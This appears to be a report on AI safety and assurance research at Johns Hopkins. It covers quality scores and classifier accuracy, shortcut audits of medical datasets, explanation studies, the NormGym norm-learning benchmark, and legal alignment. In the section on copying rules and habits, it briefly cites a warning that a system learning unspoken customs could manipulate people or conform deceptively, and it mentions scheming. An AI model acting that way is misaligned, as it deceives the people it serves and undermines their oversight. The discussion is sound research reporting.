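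The researchers had theoretical reasons to doubt that an image's quality score would indicate how a classifier performs on it, because the score and the classifier may not depend on any of the same features. Grain in a clear blue sky, for instance, might annoy a viewer without affecting a classifier.

Drenkow and Unberath used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and applied 15 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. They compared four existing quality scores with the accuracy of three classifiers. Their main measure for individual images was the AUC, which here is the chance that a score ranks a correctly classified image above a misclassified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The existing scores had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.60.

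A second classifier's confidence was a much better guide, with AUCs from 0.73 to 0.85, but using it requires another model already trained for the same task. The researchers therefore tried CLIP, a general model that matches images to text. They gave it the names of the 1,000 categories and used the strength of the best match as the quality score. This raised the AUC to between 0.67 and 0.69.

CLIP was far better at predicting average accuracy over a large group of images with the same distortion. Three ways of turning its matches into a score gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The score could therefore help a developer judge whether a whole dataset is difficult, but it is a weak basis for rejecting a single image. In a more realistic test, with distortion in only 1 to 20 per cent of the images, its average AUC was 0.64, against 0.57 for the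 best existing score.

The Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025) reposted a summary of this robustness research on social media. The experiments cover only image classification with artificial distortions. Drenkow and Unberath also point out that even a high-quality image can be difficult to classify because of what it shows.

### Fairness and hidden shortcuts in medical data

A model can treat patients unfairly because of a shortcut in its data. If one clinic sends in most of the photographs of cancerous moles, for example, a model may learn to recognise that clinic's camera. It will do well in testing and then fail at a clinic with different equipment.

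*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to search medical images for such shortcuts before anyone builds a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. Unberath and scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, co-wrote both papers.

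G-AUDIT measures the "utility" and "detectability" of each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year a photograph was taken. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image, text or table itself. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, because a model could detect it and use it to guess the answer.

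In a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, the attributes with the highest combined scores were the year and the original height and width of the image. Their detectability was between 0.86 and 0.89, even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable, at 0.42, but had a utility of zero, so using it would not help a model predict which lesions were malignant. This score does not show that the dataset is fair to people of every skin colour, since a model may still perform worse for groups with few images.

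The second dataset contains 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins medical records and is meant to train models to find language that stigmatises patients. Mark Dredze, now DSAI's director, helped create it. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the answer than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can itself indicate race or sex, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black.

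The third test used 34,386 intensive care records to predict which patients would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the lack of a temperature reading.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a shortcut could do by adding an artificial marker that models could easily detect and that was as informative as the real attribute. They then reversed the marker's meaning in the test data. The AUC fell by up to about 0.2 in the skin and intensive-care datasets. This is a constructed worst case, and a real model might never use the shortcut.

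G-AUDIT can check only the attributes that someone has recorded, and an expert still has to interpret the results. For instance, ventilator use is easy to detect in the intensive-care data, but it may be a sound medical reason to expect a higher risk of death. The method is also hard to apply to general-purpose models because it needs a defined task with known correct answers, while a chatbot handles many tasks and learns from text with few reliable labels.

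### Whether explanations help people

The evidence on interpretability is more limited. *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Unberath's group, tested whether explanations from an AI system help medical students learn to stitch wounds. The system tracked each student's hands on video and measured how far the hands turned and how far apart the thumb and index finger were. It compared these measurements with the averages for five experts and picked the three largest differences.

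The researchers randomly assigned 12 students to one of two kinds of feedback. One group read what the differences were and watched short clips of an expert making the same movements. The other group watched an expert place a complete stitch, without explanation. Students who received explanations moved closer to the experts' technique on average, and the others moved further away, but the results varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups.

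With so few students, the study could have missed a real benefit. Gomez and colleagues also note that beginners may need basic practice more than detailed feedback, and that four attempts may be too few to show improvement. The explanations concerned the students' hands, so the study does not show whether people can use an explanation to tell when an AI system is wrong, which matters more for safety.

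Chien-Ming Huang, who co-led two of the IAA's robotics projects, took part in a larger experiment that came closer to addressing that question. In 2022, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. Some saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition. When the advice was correct, physicians with the boxes made the right diagnosis 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the others. When the advice was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time. The boxes also made physicians quicker to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. Every physician received an explanation of one kind or the other, so the experiment could not show whether an explanation is better than none.

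Studies elsewhere have had mixed results on whether explanations improve the performance of clinicians working with AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of published research, covers 13 such studies. Performance improved in five and got worse in two, and the other six found no effect.

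## Whether the alignment of frontier AI is on the agenda

Most of the research described so far deals with systems that do one task, such as classifying skin lesions or routing drones. A frontier model may do many, such as drafting contracts and booking flights, so its developers have to align it for situations they cannot list in advance.

An institute can name the alignment of frontier AI as a research programme, or its members can hold posts or grants for it or publish on it. A named programme is the strongest evidence because it commits the institute, whereas a grant commits one researcher for a few years and a paper may be a side project.

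### What the institute names

DSAI does not name alignment in its own faculty advert, which Johns Hopkins University placed on a jobs board, or in its call for postdoctoral fellows, the university's *Data Science and AI Institute Postdoctoral Fellowship*.

An alignment researcher could still fit into the governance or autonomous systems cluster. But an institute that wanted to be known for alignment would probably use the word, since specialists looking for a job would search for it. DSAI seems to allow alignment work without promoting it.

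### Two professors in Washington

The university itself has used the word "alignment" more readily. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who advised OpenAI on policy until 2023, holds its chair in AI alignment and governance. In June 2024 she announced that she would join the new School of Government and Policy in Washington, DC, and the computer science faculty in the Whiting School on 1 July (Hadfield, 2024). She leads the Normativity Lab, a research group in the computer science department, and teaches a course on AI safety, alignment and governance, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Gillian K. Hadfield*. She is also a senior fellow of AI2050, which sorts its fellows by the "hard problem" they work on. Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield* lists hers as "Alignment".

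Seth Lazar, a philosopher, came to the School of Government and Policy from the Australian National University. His research group, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, dates its move to January 2025, but his *Curriculum Vitae* describes him as an incoming professor from 2026. The later date is more likely for his own appointment, since he also lists his Australian professorship as running until 2026. Johns Hopkins University's *Seth Lazar* gives the lab's subjects as AI safety, governance and resilience. In late 2025, one of the lab's members won a place on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with a mentor at Google DeepMind.

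In September 2026, Hadfield and Lazar ran a three-week fellowship with Nicholas Caputo, a governance researcher at Oxford, on how to govern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. The School of Government and Policy hosted it, not DSAI.

It is doubtful whether either professor belongs to DSAI. Hadfield's website lists nine current advisory and leadership roles, along with research positions at Google and the Vector Institute in Toronto, and DSAI is not among them. Lazar's university profile does not mention it either. No DSAI membership list has been found that would settle the question. A link would be unsurprising for Hadfield, since she has a post in the engineering school. For now it is safer to describe both as university colleagues of DSAI's members.

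### Grants for research on frontier AI

Anqi Liu is a clearer case, because Schmidt Sciences lists her as both a DSAI member and a grant holder in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. When UT Austin announced another award from the programme, it described the programme's purpose as research to "understand, predict, and control risks from frontier AI systems". Liu therefore has outside funding for work that is, at least in the funder's terms, on frontier AI.

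The funder's profile of Liu covers her general research but not her project's title or budget, so it is hard to say what the project will do. As a rough guide to its size, the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports $300,000 for another project in the same programme, though awards may vary a good deal. Distribution shift would be a natural subject, since it is Liu's speciality and Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists it among the conditions in which current tests of AI often fail. On her website, Liu describes an earlier project on auditing models, in which the two obstacles were distribution shift and the excessive computing power or data that many methods of estimating uncertainty need.

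A second Johns Hopkins computer scientist, Ziang Xiao, has a grant from the programme. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile, *Ziang Xiao*, he will examine existing AI benchmarks with the methods of psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities and traits. Psychometricians check, for example, whether an exam question measures mathematical skill or just reading speed. Xiao also plans a toolkit to help people define what they want to test and build a benchmark for it. Developers need sound tests to tell whether a model has improved, so better benchmarks would help with alignment, but they would help just as much with ordinary performance. The profile does not connect Xiao with DSAI.

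### What Hadfield means by normative competence

Hadfield's main idea in alignment is "normative competence", an AI system's ability to work out which rules a community enforces and to follow them. The system has to detect when people show disapproval, identify the behaviour that provoked it, and change what it does next.

This differs from the usual way of aligning a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write principles and train the model to follow them. Both methods set the target before users interact with the model. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that norms are too numerous, too local and too quick to change for a fixed target to capture. Hadfield and Liu are both co-authors,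 so at least one DSAI member publishes on alignment.

Many norms are also arbitrary. An office may strictly enforce a custom for queuing for coffee that nobody could deduce from general principles. Hadfield and her colleagues call such customs "silly rules" and use them in experiments because a model can follow an unfamiliar rule only by learning it during the test, so a good score cannot come from memory.

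Lazar's MINT Lab uses "normative competence" differently from Hadfield, to mean the ability to recognise and act on the reasons that apply to one's actions. A model that obeyed a cruel local custom would be competent in Hadfield's sense but could fail badly in Lazar's. According to the lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action*, its researchers test whether a model notices what matters, connects its reasons to features of the case, turns those reasons into a verdict, and judges consistently from case to case. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper from Lazar's time in Australia, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for looking mainly at whether a model reaches the same moral verdicts as people.

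### An experiment with unwritten rules

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of the kind of competence Hadfield describes. The Normativity Lab worked on it with Tianmin Shu, also of Johns Hopkins, and Hadfield's chair programme and AI2050 funded it.

The setting is a simple grid that represents a place such as a café or a clothing shop. Between six and ten figures move about in it. An AI model controls one of them, the newcomer, and simple scripts control the rest. The newcomer has an errand, for example to order at the counter and then leave. The community also has a hidden rule. The researchers wrote 50 of these, in four families:

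- where a figure may go, such as which exit it may use
- how or when it may move, such as only in one direction around the room
- how it must act towards others, such as standing in a zigzag queue
- who gets what, such as which group may sit in which seats

If an agent breaks the rule, a red cross appears on it for everyone to see. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the rule is. The researchers then freeze that written belief and give the newcomer new errands, some in the same room and some in a room it has not seen. They arrange each errand so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the errand without ever breaking the rule.

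| Newcomer, in the familiar room | Errand done with no violation | Errand completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempt for each rule | 88.0% | 100.0% |

The errands were easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule, which suggests that it mainly struggled to discover the rule, not to obey it. Claude Opus 5's score fell only slightly, to 51.3 per cent, in unfamiliar rooms, so it had mostly learned about the rule rather than the furniture. Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the familiar room.

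The human figure of 88 per cent may well overstate how a typical person would do. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, or about four people per rule, and Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt because they wanted to confirm that the puzzles were solvable. The gap between people and models could therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. They improved less after seeing others receive a red cross, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that figures had to keep away from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this rule without penalty, but didn't drop the rule until it was penalized itself. Learning this way is worrying in a place like a care home, where the first mistake may hurt someone.

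Li and colleagues took a four-billion-parameter model that had never succeeded and trained it both to choose permissible moves and to judge other figures' moves. Its success rate on rules it had not seen in training rose only to 13.7 per cent, and it was still no better at learning from what others did. They trained only this small model, so a larger one might respond differently.

Real communities are harder than this one, where the rules of the grid never change, every violation brings an immediate and visible penalty, and the other figures follow scripts. A person who breaks a custom at work may notice only that colleagues are a little cooler the next day.

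### Copying rules and habits alike

Wynn and colleagues studied a less obvious penalty. Their newcomer, a small language model, answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two other models. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response." and the newcomer has to guess what it did wrong.

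A memory of earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, even when a much stronger model replaced the original one. The newcomer did better when a separate component edited each message to fit the community's habits, though the results varied widely with the rule and the component's model.

A more revealing test gave the other models quirks that nobody enforced, such as always using a certain symbol. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the rule. The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and adding long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer kept copying and ran out of space. With the best-performing model in the editing component, its exam accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside.

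NormGym reports a somewhat more encouraging result. Li and colleagues added a harmless shared habit to eight communities whose rules GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it kept a perfect score in six of the eight. The difference may be due to the red crosses, which show exactly which move was wrong, whereas silence is ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a far stronger model than the small newcomer in the other experiment, and Li and colleagues tested it only on rules it found easy.

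Wynn and colleagues warn that a system that learns a group's unspoken customs could use them to manipulate people or to conform deceptively. Normative competence also gives a system no grounds for refusing a bad norm, which is one reason to look for a source of rules with more authority than local custom.

### Law as a source of rules

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), whose 17 authors include Hadfield and Lazar, argues that AI systems should be designed to follow the law. Companies now largely write the principles that govern their own models, with little public say. Laws in a democracy come from institutions that the public can influence and challenge. They are also more detailed than a company's list of principles, since courts have tested them in real disputes, and legislatures can update them.

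The proposal has three parts. An AI system could follow the content of the law much as a person must, so that an agent building a website would not copy copyrighted pictures without permission. It could also use lawyers' methods to interpret its instructions. If they tell it to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account, it could look at similar past cases and at the purpose of the instruction. Finally, developers could model the system's role on existing legal relationships. An assistant that handles someone's money could have a human agent's duties to stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when instructions are unclear.

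One objection is that laws can be unjust. Kolt and colleagues reply that a well-aligned system clearly must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. A system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, so they suggest international human rights as a possible standard when domestic law falls short. This answers the extreme cases, but somebody still has to decide when a law is bad enough to disobey, and relying on the law was supposed to spare companies and their models that kind of decision. Kolt and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since they present legal compliance as a minimum and expect developers to use other methods as well.

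The paper is only partly from Johns Hopkins, since its lead authors work at the Hebrew University and Oxford. It surveys a field and reports no experiments. The two experimental papers are more fully Johns Hopkins work, but neither tests for deception, scheming (when a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it) or dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons. They also don't test methods for overseeing models more capable than their overseers. Other computer scientists at the university may study these problems, but the output of two research groups doesn't show whether they do.

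### From machines with one task to general-purpose agents

If DSAI did take up frontier AI, it could start from Johns Hopkins's existing expertise in assurance. Kolt and colleagues give this idea some support by recommending that companies produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets an acceptable standard before and after release. They also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for high-risk uses. Engineers who assure drones and medical devices do similar work. Some of Liu's methods may also transfer, because the cap on how far a new system can depart from a trusted one depends on the probabilities of actions, not on the kind of machine taking them.

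In its description of the programme that funds Liu, Schmidt Sciences warns that tests of AI often fail when a system uses tools or works through a long series of interactions, and that artificial scenarios can mislead if they differ from real use. General-purpose agents routinely use tools and work through long interactions. A safety case for a drone can specify the route, the weather and the job, but one for a general-purpose assistant can't list every task and condition in advance, because users may ask for almost anything. G-AUDIT, the method for finding shortcuts in medical data, has the same limitation.

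The IAA's highway project shows the difficulty in practice, because its safety monitor relies on a conventional system that can take over. An agent halfway through negotiating a contract has no such system. Its best fallback may be to stop and ask a person, which works only if someone is available and understands what the agent has been doing.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored much better in NormGym once it had the rule, which also suggests that a clear specification matters a lot. Assurance methods are therefore likely to transfer best where a developer narrows a general model to one job, such as booking hospital appointments, and can again say what the system should do and under what conditions.
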